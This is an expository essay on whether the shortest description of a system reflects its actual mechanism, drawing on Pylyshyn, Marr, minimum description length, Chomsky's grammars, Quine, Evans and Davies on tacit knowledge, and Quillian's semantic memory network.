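# Whether the most economical description of a system shows how it computes

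## Economical descriptions and the computations behind behaviour

An economical description of a system covers its behaviour with the fewest or shortest statements, by some stated measure. Such a description can be entirely accurate about what the system does without showing how the system does it. The description has psychological reality if its parts correspond to states or processes that produce the behaviour. The term comes from the study of language and mind, but it applies equally well to machines.

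Researchers have long disputed whether the economy of a description is ever evidence that it is psychologically real. The dispute began in linguistics, over grammars. It has since come up in research on memory and reasoning, in explanations of how people run to catch a ball, and in attempts to work out what trained neural networks compute. Following it requires a few distinctions, most of which can be illustrated with an example from school arithmetic.

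### Three ways to add the numbers from 1 to n

Three imaginary machines each take a whole number n from 1 to 100 and return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The formula machine calculates n(n+1)/2. The loop machine starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The table machine holds a list of 100 answers and returns the nth. All three return the same answer for every input in the range, such as 5,050 for 100.

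The machines behave differently outside the range. Given 101, the formula machine and the loop machine return 5,151, while the table machine has no entry. They also behave differently when something breaks. If the formula machine loses its halving step, every answer is twice the correct value. If the loop machine's counter skips 37, the answers up to 36 stay correct and every later one is 37 too low. If the table machine loses its 37th entry, it fails only on 37. An observer could identify the machine from a page of such errors, but not from a record of correct outputs within the range.

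Running time gives a less complete clue. The formula machine does one addition, one multiplication and one halving, whatever n is. The table machine does one look-up. The loop machine does n additions, so it takes about ten times as long for an input of 100 as for an input of 10. If each basic operation takes a fixed time, the way running time changes with n would identify the loop machine but would not distinguish the other two, since neither slows down as n grows.

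### Behavioural and strong equivalence

Two procedures are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated range. They are strongly equivalent when they also use the same representations and the same steps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew this distinction and called behavioural equivalence "weak" equivalence. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) explained by analogy with computers that two systems are strongly equivalent only if they run the same algorithm on the same data structures. This requires the same functional architecture, meaning the set of basic operations a system can perform without any further program. The adding machines are behaviourally equivalent from 1 to 100, but no two of them are strongly equivalent.

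The words "in a stated range" matter because the formula and the loop agree on every whole number, but the table agrees with them only up to 100, and an investigator who never tried 101 would not find out. Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* uses ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a therapist's manner, as a larger example of equivalence only in outputs. ELIZA fitted incoming sentences into templates and built replies from them without understanding language, yet Weizenbaum had trouble convincing some users that they were not talking to a person.

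The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that if two models produce the same behaviour, behavioural data cannot, even in principle, tell us which is correct. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, replied that this kind of argument would also leave the shape of the Earth undecided, since physicists too have only observations to go on. More specifically, he answered that behaviour comes in different kinds. A model must reproduce a person's answer to a problem, but it has to account for the time the person took through the number of steps it runs, because that time is evidence about the process. If a program printed the right answer and a correctly predicted reaction time, but calculated the time from a separate equation, it would fit all the data and no psychologist would accept it as a model of the process.

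Pylyshyn used this to develop a test he called complexity equivalence. Two procedures pass if changing the input changes their use of time or memory in the same way. Replacing a fixed series of operations with one larger operation does not affect the test result, because the series always takes the same time and memory. A loop cannot be replaced this way because its number of repetitions depends on the input, so the loop machine fails the test against either of the other two machines. The formula machine and the table machine pass against each other, although the first calculates and the second only retrieves, so complexity equivalence can be a necessary condition of strong equivalence but not a sufficient one.

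*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* disputes that timing can do even this much. It argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can bear on the choice between computational models unless the types of state in the models correlate with types of brain state, so mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain. The adding machines give this objection some force. A table machine that waited n ticks before answering would reproduce the loop machine's timing exactly, and an observer could identify the delay only by inspecting the machine's insides or making an assumption about them. Pylyshyn could reply that a delay added purely to match the data is the sort of free parameter that a good theory avoids. But that reply appeals to economy, so it cannot settle whether economy is a guide to mechanism.

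### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related set of distinctions. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, held that anyone who wants to understand an information-processing machine completely must understand it at three levels. The top level is the computational theory: what the machine computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. Below it comes the level of representation and algorithm, which covers the form of the input and output and the steps that lead from one to the other. At the bottom is the hardware. (An earlier working paper by Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.)

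Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition before anyone chooses a numeral system or a method of carrying digits. A child with a pencil and a register built from transistors may use the same method, though the hardware is very different.

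The three adding machines share a computational theory but use different algorithms. The expression n(n+1)/2 correctly describes what all three compute between 1 and 100, even though two of them never multiply. It is false of the loop machine and the table machine only if it is read as a description of their steps. Much of the trouble over economical descriptions comes from confusing these two levels, which is easy to do because the same formula can express both claims.

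Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, with a wide choice available at each, which makes it hard to deduce the algorithm from the task. He thought experiments on perception could help, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Largely because of such evidence, he and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes.

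### Kinds of economy

So far "economical" has meant roughly "short". There are at least four things one might count, and the adding machines rank differently on them.

| | Formula machine | Loop machine | Table machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in the procedure | 1 | 3 (set the total to zero, add the next number, repeat up to n) | 100 |
| Numbers kept in memory | none beyond the input | a counter and a running total | 100 answers, or 1,300 bits at 13 bits each |
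| Steps when n is 100 | 3 | 100 additions | 1 look-up |
| Parts active for one input | all 3 operations | the adder and the counter | 1 entry out of 100 |

The formula machine uses the fewest statements and the least storage, while the table machine takes the fewest steps at run time and has the fewest parts at work for any one input. The loop machine is best on none of these four measures, but an engineer who had an adder and no multiplier would probably build it. We can't say which machine is most economical overall until someone decides how many bits of storage a saved step is worth. That depends on a particular machine's circumstances, which the list of correct sums does not include.

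The table machine's great advantage in number of steps depends on its architecture. A look-up takes one step only on a machine that can fetch an item directly by its address. A Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised computer, stores its symbols along a tape. Pylyshyn notes that if one imitates an addressed look-up on it, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of stored strings.

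An apparently wasteful procedure fits some evidence about human memory better than a more economical one. In an experiment that Dawson describes, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list and then judge, as fast as they could, whether a given item was on it. They could compare the item with each member of the list and stop at a match, or they could always search the whole list. Both procedures give the same answers, but the timing should differ. If people stop at a match, they search on average only half the list before a "yes", so each extra item on the list should delay "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. Sternberg found that each extra item delayed both answers equally, as expected if people always search the whole list. Although this exhaustive search seems to involve unnecessary comparisons, Sternberg proposed a model of the scanning process in which it was the more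 efficient procedure. This is possible because comparisons need not be the only operations that take time.

### Description length

The most exact theory of economy concerns the length of descriptions. It starts from the fact that any regularity in data makes it possible to write the data in fewer symbols. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-digit string made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program can print this string, but for a string of 10,000 coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself.

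The description length of data D under a hypothesis H is the sum

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is available. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H), so that an outcome with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis with the smallest sum. When one fits a curve to scattered points, a straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to record, and a curve that bends through every point leaves no errors but needs many coefficients. The smallest sum usually lies somewhere between them.

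An invented example shows how the measure applies to language. Suppose that writing out the past tense of an English verb takes 20 bits, so a plain list for 1,000 verbs takes 20,000 bits. Suppose also that a rule for adding -ed takes 100 bits to state and gives the right form for 850 of the verbs. Each of the other 150 needs 30 bits, because an entry on the list of exceptions must identify its verb (about 10 bits, to pick one out of 1,000) as well as supply the form. The total is 100 + 150 × 30 = 4,600 bits, less than a quarter of the length of the plain list. With these figures, the rule would still give the shorter description even if 663 of the 1,000 verbs were irregular.

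By this measure the rule with its exceptions is clearly the better description, but it does not show what a speaker has in memory. One speaker might store the rule and the 150 exceptions, while another might store the rule and all 1,000 forms, including the regular ones, which takes 20,100 bits. Both would produce the same past tense for every verb on the list, and both would add -ed to a verb they had never heard before. An experiment with made-up verbs could exclude a speaker who had only the list, but it would not distinguish between these two speakers, even though one stores 15,500 more bits than the other.

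The total also doesn't settle which parts of a description belong to the hypothesis. It is 4,600 whether the exceptions count as part of the grammar (L(H) = 4,600, L(D|H) = 0) or as data that the rule fails to explain (L(H) = 100, L(D|H) = 4,500). *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) makes the general point as a technical correction. A hypothesis that permits the observed data and nothing else always achieves the minimum, so the aim has to be a nearly minimal sum whose first part is simple. That aim is reasonable, but it adds a requirement to the shortest total, and a person who wants the first part to stand for "the rule in the speaker's head" is relying on that requirement.

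Description length is also a poor guide to procedure because it can be defined by the function alone. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on measuring the complexity of neural networks, defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it. This definition is sensible if one cares about the function, but it gives the same number for all three adding machines between 1 and 100, because they compute the same function there. That number comes from whichever procedure is shortest to write, even if the machine being studied runs a longer one.

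### How much depends on the language

The description lengths in the past-tense example were invented, and any such lengths may be a matter of choice. Grünwald acknowledges that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and that the procedure risks becoming arbitrary without some principle for choosing the code.

Kolmogorov complexity removes part of the arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in any chosen general-purpose language, that prints the data and then halts. Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Their result, the invariance theorem, states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every piece of data, the shortest programs in A and B differ in length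 by at most c. This is because one can write an interpreter in B that runs programs in A. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in A gives a program in B that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on the data. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states the theorem in a more general form, in which some computable method of description is the best of all, up to an additive constant.

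For very large bodies of data a constant hardly matters. For short hypotheses it may be all that matters. Say that c is 500 bits. If one hypothesis is shorter than another by more than 1,000 bits in language A, it will be shorter in language B as well, since each length can shift by 500 bits at most. If it is shorter by only 50 bits, a change of language can reverse the order. The adding procedures are well within this danger zone. In a language with multiplication built in, the formula takes a few symbols. In a language whose only arithmetic is addition, one must first define multiplication as repeated addition, and the formula comes out longer than the loop. In a language with a single command for summing a run of numbers, the loop takes one word. Grünwald accordingly remarks that the theorem does not say much about small samples, where the winning hypothesis may depend on accidents of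 syntax. (There is a practical obstacle too: no program can find the shortest program for every piece of data, so working statisticians use more restricted codes, whose lengths they can actually calculate.)

The theorem would help a psychologist more if the description were known to be in the same language as the system. Marr points out that Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary numerals do the opposite. The final step of the formula, halving n(n+1), takes almost no work in binary, because n(n+1) is always even and dropping the last digit of an even binary number halves it. Whether the formula is the economical choice for a given machine therefore depends on how that machine represents numbers, which is one of the facts that an economical description was supposed to help us discover.

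### Economy for the theorist and economy for the system

Economy might benefit two different parties. A theorist wants a description that is short to write, quick to teach and easy to calculate with. A system, or whatever built it, benefits from using less memory, time, energy and materials. These interests may coincide, but they don't have to.

Planetary motion is the standard example of a system that can be described economically by rules it does not itself use. Pylyshyn observes that one can describe the motion of planets by rules, and that physicists do not argue over which of two equally predictive formulations of mechanics the planets really use. Suppose a psychologist has 40 rules that account for some human ability, then finds 30 that account for exactly the same behaviour. Whether this reduction matters to a theory of the mind depends on what the rules are meant to represent. If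 they only summarise the behaviour, the shorter set is just more convenient. If each rule is meant to correspond to a particular internal object or property, the two sets describe physically different systems, and at most one can be right about the people in question.

The mathematics of description length does not settle whether the most economical description of a system shows how it computes. Grünwald considers it a merit of the minimum description length principle that one can use it without assuming that any of the candidate hypotheses is true. Compression and prediction are closely related, and a short description that predicts well is useful for that purpose whether or not it resembles the process that generated the data. The principle is not meant to reveal mechanisms, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to, but people who cite it to support claims about mechanism sometimes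 forget this.

The resources that limit a system may be quite different from any the theorist counts. Marr noted that conventional computers have about as many connections as logic gates, while a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring takes few resources and can grow in three dimensions. A procedure that needs an enormous number of connections but very few successive steps might therefore be wasteful in a computer and efficient in a brain. Inferring how a system works from its shortest description requires the further premise that whatever shaped the system, whether evolution, learning or an engineer, was under pressure to minimise the same quantity that the description minimises. This premise is false for the table machine. The formula is shorter than the table and describes the machine's answers perfectly up to 100, but whoever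 built the machine presumably had plenty of memory and did not want to wait for a multiplication.

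## What makes a description psychologically real

The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children learn a language by choosing the shortest grammar that agrees with what they have heard. If he was right, a linguist who finds the shortest grammar may also have found the one that speakers know.

A grammar in Chomsky's sense is a finite set of rules that generates all the well-formed sentences of a language and gives each a structure, usually drawn as a tree. It is also meant as a theory of what the speaker knows. According to *Psychosyntax* (Pereplyotchik, 2017), Chomsky argued in 1965 that linguists should primarily study the tacit knowledge behind a speaker's competence, meaning knowledge the speaker uses but cannot put into words. Philosophers and psychologists immediately asked what could make one set of rules, rather than another, the one a speaker tacitly knows.

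### The shortest grammar in a fixed notation

Many grammars agree with any limited sample of sentences. Chomsky's evaluation measure ranks these grammars by how many symbols each needs in a fixed notation, with the shortest ranked highest. In terms of description length, choosing the shortest grammar minimises L(H), the length of the hypothesis, among the hypotheses compatible with the data.

The ranking obviously depends on the notation. Chomsky's example, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, was the English auxiliary. Every English verb phrase of the relevant kind has a tense. It may also have a modal such as "may", the perfect ("have" plus a participle) and the progressive ("be" plus "-ing"), always in that order. There are eight possible patterns, from tense alone ("sings") to all four elements ("may have been singing"), and eight separate rules for them take 20 symbols. If the notation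 uses parentheses for optional elements, a single rule is enough:

Aux → Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive)

With parentheses, the rule for the English auxiliary takes four symbols instead of 20, not counting "Aux". Chomsky compared it with an invented language that has six patterns, four of which put the same elements in rotated orders, such as Tense Modal Perfect Progressive and Modal Perfect Progressive Tense. The rules for these six patterns also take 20 symbols. They contain a regularity, but parentheses don't shorten them, while a notation with a sign for rotation would.

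Chomsky concluded that using parentheses to abbreviate rules amounts to an empirical hypothesis that children expect optional elements in a fixed order and do not expect rotations of that order. Suppose a child has heard every auxiliary pattern except the longest. With parentheses as the only abbreviation, a grammar that permits just those seven patterns needs at least three rules and nine symbols, while a grammar that permits all eight needs only four symbols. A child who prefers the grammar with fewer symbols should therefore accept "may have been singing" without having heard that pattern before.

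Chomsky denied that linguists could apply a general notion of simplicity from outside their subject to grammars. They would have to discover the right measure by finding out which grammars children acquire from which data, in many languages. A grammar's shortness is then evidence about speakers only to the extent that other evidence supports the measure. Even a well-supported measure would concern how children acquire a grammar, and they might use some quicker procedure to follow a conversation.

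### Counting transformations

In the 1960s, psychologists tested whether people use a grammar's rules when they listen and speak. Transformational grammars of that period derived the structure of one sentence type from another by rules called transformations. For example, deriving "The cat wasn't chased by the dog" from the structure behind "The dog chased the cat" requires a passive transformation and a negative one. According to the derivational theory of complexity, listeners perform the corresponding operations one after another, so sentences with more transformations should take longer to process.

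Early experiments supported the prediction. George Miller and Kathryn McKean asked people to change a sentence silently into another form and then find the result in a list. Making a sentence both negative and passive added roughly the sum of the times that each change added alone. Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock read people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words and asked them to recall both. People recalled fewer of the words after sentences with more transformations, as if the transformations took up space in memory. The second result is more relevant because Miller and McKean told their subjects to transform the sentences, and people who can do this on request don't necessarily do it while listening.

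Later results were less favourable. Dan Slobin found that a passive caused little extra difficulty when only one reading made sense, as in "The flowers are being watered by the girl", since flowers do not water girls. Other sentences contradicted the predictions made by counting grammatical steps. The grammar of the time derived "The boy was hit" from a full passive by deleting "by someone", yet the shorter sentence was no harder to understand. It also derived "the red house" from "the house that is red", and the extra steps did not slow people down.

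Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed the experiments in *The Psychology of Language* in 1974. They found good evidence that listeners recover the structures a grammar assigns to sentences, but no good evidence that they do so by running through the grammar's transformations. Some parts of a description can therefore be psychologically real when others are not. A tree may correspond to something in the listener even if the rules the linguist used to derive it do not.

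Defenders of a closer connection have replied in different ways. Joan Bresnan changed the grammar so that a speaker's mental dictionary lists passive verb forms, which leaves no passive transformation to perform. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg kept the transformations but questioned the timing assumption, because a listener who carries out several operations in parallel may finish five as quickly as two. Colin Phillips and Alec Marantz later argued that linguists had rejected the theory too soon. Part of their argument was that some of the counterexamples relied on grammatical analyses that linguists have since abandoned.

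Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they show that a count of transformations predicts little on its own. Predicting processing time requires a grammar, a procedure for using it, and a time for each operation. If the prediction fails, any of the three may be wrong. A defender who can adjust the operation times after each experiment can reconcile almost any grammar with the results, so the experiments support a grammar only if something else fixes those times beforehand.

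### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher W. V. Quine had a more basic doubt. He thought it unclear what it would mean for speakers to follow one grammar unconsciously when another grammar permits exactly the same sentences. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two such grammars of English, one based on the old Latin grammarians and the other on the more streamlined work of Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, and boys at another school learn it from the second. In the end they all sound alike. His argument goes roughly like this:

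1. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly. It guides behaviour only if it is among the causes, which for Quine required that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it.
2. Both grammars fit the English of all the boys, and that of native speakers, because they permit the same sentences. Each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.
3. Native speakers cannot state either grammar, so neither guides them in this sense.
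4. Chomsky nevertheless holds that native speakers unconsciously follow one of the two. For this to make sense, it must have some connection with how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances.
5. Their judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot provide the connection, because the two grammars agree on every sentence.
6. Anyone who claims that speakers follow one grammar and not the other must therefore say which further dispositions would decide the matter.

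This conclusion leaves open whether unconscious rules exist. Quine said that inquiry could convince him that they do, given clear criteria, and he suggested that the relevant dispositions might be to accept certain transformations or inferences. But he ruled out settling the matter simply by asking speakers. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. A linguist who asks speakers which constituents are "real" is asking a question that the linguist does not yet know how to interpret.

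According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Thomas Nagel thought we may credit people with unconscious knowledge of a rule if, on hearing it clearly stated, they recognise it "from the inside" as one they have followed all along. Stephen Stich objected that few people would recognise the abstract and technical rules that linguists propose. Even if they did, this would not show that they use the rules in ordinary speech.

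Quine also considered a defence based on economy: any rival grammar that permits the same sentences might be so complicated that speakers are bound to share the one manageable grammar. He replied that the linguist can then carry on choosing the simplest grammar that permits the right sentences, without mentioning unconscious preferences. The claim that speakers prefer one grammar has content only when its rivals are comparably simple, and then simplicity can't show which one they prefer. Trees, too, might be included for the theorist's convenience, because rules for building new sentences are easier to state if they can refer to the structure of old ones.

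Chomsky replied, in several works from the 1970s and 1980s, that Quine had only pointed out the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Any finite body of data is compatible with more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics. Astronomers infer the reactions inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface, and nobody asks them to show that the reactions have "physical reality" beyond the evidence for the theory. Linguists studying English can also use evidence other than judgements about English sentences. If all children start with the same capacity for language, a fact about Japanese can count against a hypothesis about that capacity, and so against a grammar of English that depends on that hypothesis.

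This answers anyone who argues that if two grammars agree on sentences, there is no fact about which one speakers use. It does less to answer the request for a criterion, since astronomers can at least say what it is for a reaction to take place inside the sun. Quine and Chomsky were closer here than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Quine allowed that dispositions beyond judgements of well-formedness might decide between equivalent grammars, and Chomsky insisted that there was plenty of further evidence. But neither had given a detailed account of which evidence would favour which set of rules.

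Fodor proposed a general principle in 1968, before the experiments on transformations had ended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is that if the best possible simulation of a human ability follows a sequence of instructions, then people who have the ability tacitly know those instructions. The justification is that like effects have like causes. But the formula machine and the table machine have identical effects up to 100 and quite different causes. The principle is plausible only if "best possible" includes a match in timing, errors and learning as well as in output, and then those matches provide most of the evidence that people know the instructions.

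### A language of 100 sentences

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher of language Gareth Evans gave the account that Quine had asked for, though for meanings rather than grammar. He used a tiny imaginary language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a names John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

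In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) compares two theories of this language. T1 has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. T2 has 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one that makes a sentence true if and only if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences. T2 is shorter, but that alone does not make it a true description of how a speaker understands them.

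Evans proposed treating the theories as claims about causes. If T1 is true of a speaker, the speaker's understanding depends on 100 separate states, whereas if T2 is true, it depends on 20, one for each word. Under T2, understanding a sentence involves two of these states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences. The two claims have different consequences for how speakers learn to understand sentences and how they lose that ability.

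A speaker with T2 can meet all 20 words in as few as ten sentences and should then understand the other 90 sentences on first hearing, while a speaker with T1 must learn those 90 one by one. A speaker with T2 loses all ten sentences that contain a if damage destroys the state for a. If the damage also destroys the state for F, the speaker loses 19 sentences rather than 20, because Fa contains both. A speaker with T1 could lose any collection of sentences. If ten of that speaker's 100 entries disappeared at random, the chance that the lost sentences all shared a name or all shared a predicate would be about one in 870 billion.

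Evans did not think this made the speaker's relation to the axioms a kind of belief. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from friends or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else they want and believe. The state for *a* contributes only to understanding sentences that contain *a*. Evans still called such states "tacit knowledge". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)*, a philosophical essay that defends much of his reasoning, objects to the phrase because a state with no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts is not knowledge in any ordinary sense. The choice of phrase does not affect the evidence for the states.

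Martin Davies pointed out that the pattern of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores the 100 sentence meanings of T1 in the cells of a ten-by-ten grid, with one kind of nutrient keeping the rows alive and another the columns. If the supply to a row or column fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with a certain name or predicate, just as a speaker with T2 would. But the loss depends on how nutrients reach the cells and has nothing to do with the meanings stored there.

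To exclude such cases, Davies added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker learns that Fa is about Jane and not John, because a is Jane's name. A speaker with T2 changes one axiom and then understands all ten sentences containing a differently, while a speaker with the grid corrects one cell and leaves the other nine unchanged. Revision can also distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, in which each predicate axiom includes its own instructions for combining with a name, instead of a general axiom for combining words.

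| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences lost with one word's axiom | does not apply | 10 | 10 |
| Changes needed if every sentence moves from present to past tense | 100 | 1 | 10 |

By number of axioms, T3 is the most economical of the three. But if a speaker who learned the new tense from a few predicates at once applied it to all the others, this would be evidence for T2, which has one axiom more. (Davies called his paper on the subject "Can a 5% difference matter?")

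*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* does not rule out that a more elaborate grid could also pass the revision test, because Davies did not fully explain what makes a causal process sensitive to information. The grid would need a mechanism that correctly updated the nine related cells when one cell changed. To do this for arbitrary corrections, the mechanism would have to separate the information in Fa about a from the information about F. It would then be hard to claim that the speaker has only a list of whole sentences.

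Davies requires the structure of the theory to mirror the causal structure of the speaker. If the theory derives the meanings of several sentences from a single axiom, a single state of the speaker should help explain why the speaker understands all of them. This is a demanding form of psychological reality, because it applies to how the theory derives its results as well as to the results themselves. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. The philosopher Budding argues that large language models can, because their architecture allows them to meet Davies's conditions.

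Crispin Wright accepted that the evidence Evans described would be significant but questioned what it was evidence for. One could keep T1 and add a purely causal note that one state of the nervous system is involved in every sentence containing the name *a*. The facts about learning and loss would then give no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about the meanings of words. Alexander Miller replied that a theory which has to deliver the correct meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms look like. Wright also noticed that T2 has 21 axioms, while Evans mentions only 20 states. Evans had defined the state for a name partly by what the speaker does on meeting it with a predicate, so that state already included the ability to combine the two, and nothing was left for the twenty-first axiom to describe. In this respect, his states fit T3 at least as well as T2.

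### Level 1.5

Wright thought that the axioms of a theory of meaning might not correspond one to one with states of the brain. He compared the theorist to someone who wants to know how pigeons find their way home, and who first writes a program that could do it and then asks how a bird might embody the program. Christopher Peacocke looked for a level at which such a program could be true of a speaker without matching every step. He called it level 1.5 because it lies between Marr's computational theory and the level of representation and algorithm. A description at level 1.5 specifies what information a system draws on to compute a function, but not the procedure it uses.

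On Peacocke's view, a grammar is psychologically real if the speaker's processing draws on the information that its rules state, even if the processing does not follow the order of the linguist's derivations. Different algorithms can draw on the same information. To sum the first n numbers, one machine multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, while another halves whichever of the two numbers is even and then multiplies. Both draw on the fact that the sum is n(n + 1)/2, whereas a machine that looks up the sum in a table does not.

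This would explain how the derivational theory of complexity could fail without discrediting the grammar. It also makes the grammar harder to test, since two speakers who draw on the same information may take different amounts of time to process a sentence. Patterns of learning, loss and revision are more useful evidence at this level, because they depend more on which pieces of information a speaker has than on the order in which the speaker uses them.

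### Exchanging representations for processes

An argument John Anderson made in 1978 casts doubt on any such test that relies on behaviour alone. He was writing about mental imagery, and psychologists disagreed about whether people use something like pictures or lists of statements. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid shape, and found that the time to answer rose steadily with the angle between the two. The natural explanation is that people rotate a mental picture, but updating a list of each corner's coordinates in small steps would produce the same times.

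Anderson's argument made this trade-off general. Take a model that applies a process P to a representation R, and a second representation R′ that carries the same information. There is then a translation f from R to R′ that one can reverse. Define a new process P′ that translates R′ back into R, applies P, and translates the result into R′ again:

P′ = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

The second model gives the same answers as the first, so data about answers can test a representation only together with a process.

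The result applies only if the two representations carry the same information. If one discards an object's colour and the other keeps it, a memory test can distinguish them. The construction also does not produce a wholly independent rival. A system that carried out P′ would rebuild R every time and apply P to it, so the original model would correctly describe the middle of the process. A real competitor would have to work on R′ directly, and the argument does not guarantee that such a process would be as simple or fast.

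Timing is another obstacle, since translation in both directions takes steps. A theorist can assume that these steps are very quick, or that P runs faster in the second model to make up for them, but these speeds are free parameters of the kind Pylyshyn objected to. If we set the speeds from experiments on other tasks, the two models may well predict different response times.

Anderson thought that physiological evidence might distinguish pictures from statements where behavioural evidence could not. In much of his later work, he explained behaviour as a good adaptation to the environment, which requires fewer commitments about internal representations. His argument is strongest when the evidence comes from one task and one kind of measurement, and weaker against the combination of evidence that Evans and Davies had in mind. A rival description then has to account for how people learn, which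 abilities they lose together and how a correction spreads, preferably without a special assumption for each.

### Grammars without minds

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), the philosopher Michael Devitt rejected the assumption that a grammar has to be about the mind. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, quotes Devitt's claim that "linguistics is not part of psychology". Devitt held that a grammar describes a linguistic reality made up of the spoken and written symbols that speakers produce. He distinguished the theory of a competence from the theory of its products. For example, a theory of horseshoes is not a theory of the blacksmith, and the rules of chess don't describe how a player decides on a move.

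On this view, a grammar can be true, and even the best available, even if its rules are in nobody's mind, so calling it psychologically real is a further claim. A speaker's competence must still respect the grammar, meaning that it lets the speaker produce and understand sentences with the structures the grammar describes. The table machine respects the formula n(n+1)/2 in the same way, without containing it.

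Slezak objects that Devitt is attacking a position Chomsky does not hold. Devitt's main target is the thesis that speakers represent the rules of the grammar roughly as they would be written in a book, and Chomsky has repeatedly said that he does not use "represent" in that way. Slezak also thinks that Devitt, by appealing to linguistic reality, returns to the performance data that Chomsky wanted linguists to look behind. In 1965, Chomsky wrote that the dispute over mentalism in linguistics "has to do only with goals and interests".

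That remark is a partial concession to Devitt, since people with different interests may study different things, including English sentences. It is harder for Devitt to explain what makes one of two equivalent grammars true of the sentences, because nothing in the sound wave of a sentence ABC shows whether A belongs with B. Devitt can answer that sentences have their structure through their relations to speakers, as a banknote has its value through its relations to the people who use it. But then some facts about speakers must determine which grammar is true, even if the grammar doesn't describe those facts.

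When people read "The horse raced past the barn fell", they usually stumble at the last word, because they have taken "raced" as the main verb and must regroup the sentence. Pereplyotchik uses such effects, along with evidence that people are more likely to use a sentence structure after hearing it, to argue that listeners build mental representations of sentence structure. But he treats the grammar itself as a set of dispositions embodied in how people process language. On this view, a listener could represent the structure of each sentence without storing a statement of any of the grammar's rules.

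## Redundant storage in category memory and in language

Someone who knows that canaries are birds, that birds are animals, and that animals have skin can infer that canaries have skin without being told. Cognitive economy is the hypothesis that human memory relies on such inferences, storing a shared fact only once, at the most general category it applies to, and deriving the rest when needed. The alternative is redundant storage, in which memory also keeps facts that a person could derive from others already stored.

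People with either kind of memory would give the same answers about canaries, so psychologists have studied how long the answers take and what happens when people learn categories invented by an experimenter.

### Quillian's tree

The computer scientist Ross Quillian designed an economical memory in the 1960s, while trying to write a program that could understand English text. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a teaching text, he expected both storage space and search time to be problems. His solution was a network with a node for each category. Category links join each node to the next more general one, such as canary to bird and bird to animal. Property links attach facts to nodes, such as "can sing" to canary and "has skin" to animal.

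To check whether a canary has skin, the search starts with the properties stored at canary. Finding no match, it moves up to bird and then to animal. Exceptions go on the lower node. "Cannot fly" is attached to ostrich, so the search finds it before reaching "can fly" at bird.

In a small invented hierarchy, one top category has five properties of its own, two middle categories add four each, and eight species, four to a middle category, add two each. Storing each property once takes 5 + 2 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 29 property links. If every category instead has its own copy of everything true of it, each species needs 11 links, each middle category nine and the top category five, for a total of 111.

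| | Each fact stored once | Every fact stored everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Property links | 29 | 111 |
| Category links | 10 | 18 |
| Steps from a species to a property of the top category | 2 | 0 |

The redundant memory has 18 category links because each species needs a direct link to the top category as well as to its middle one. Retrieving a fact from it never requires inference. But each additional species adds 13 links, compared with three in the economical memory.

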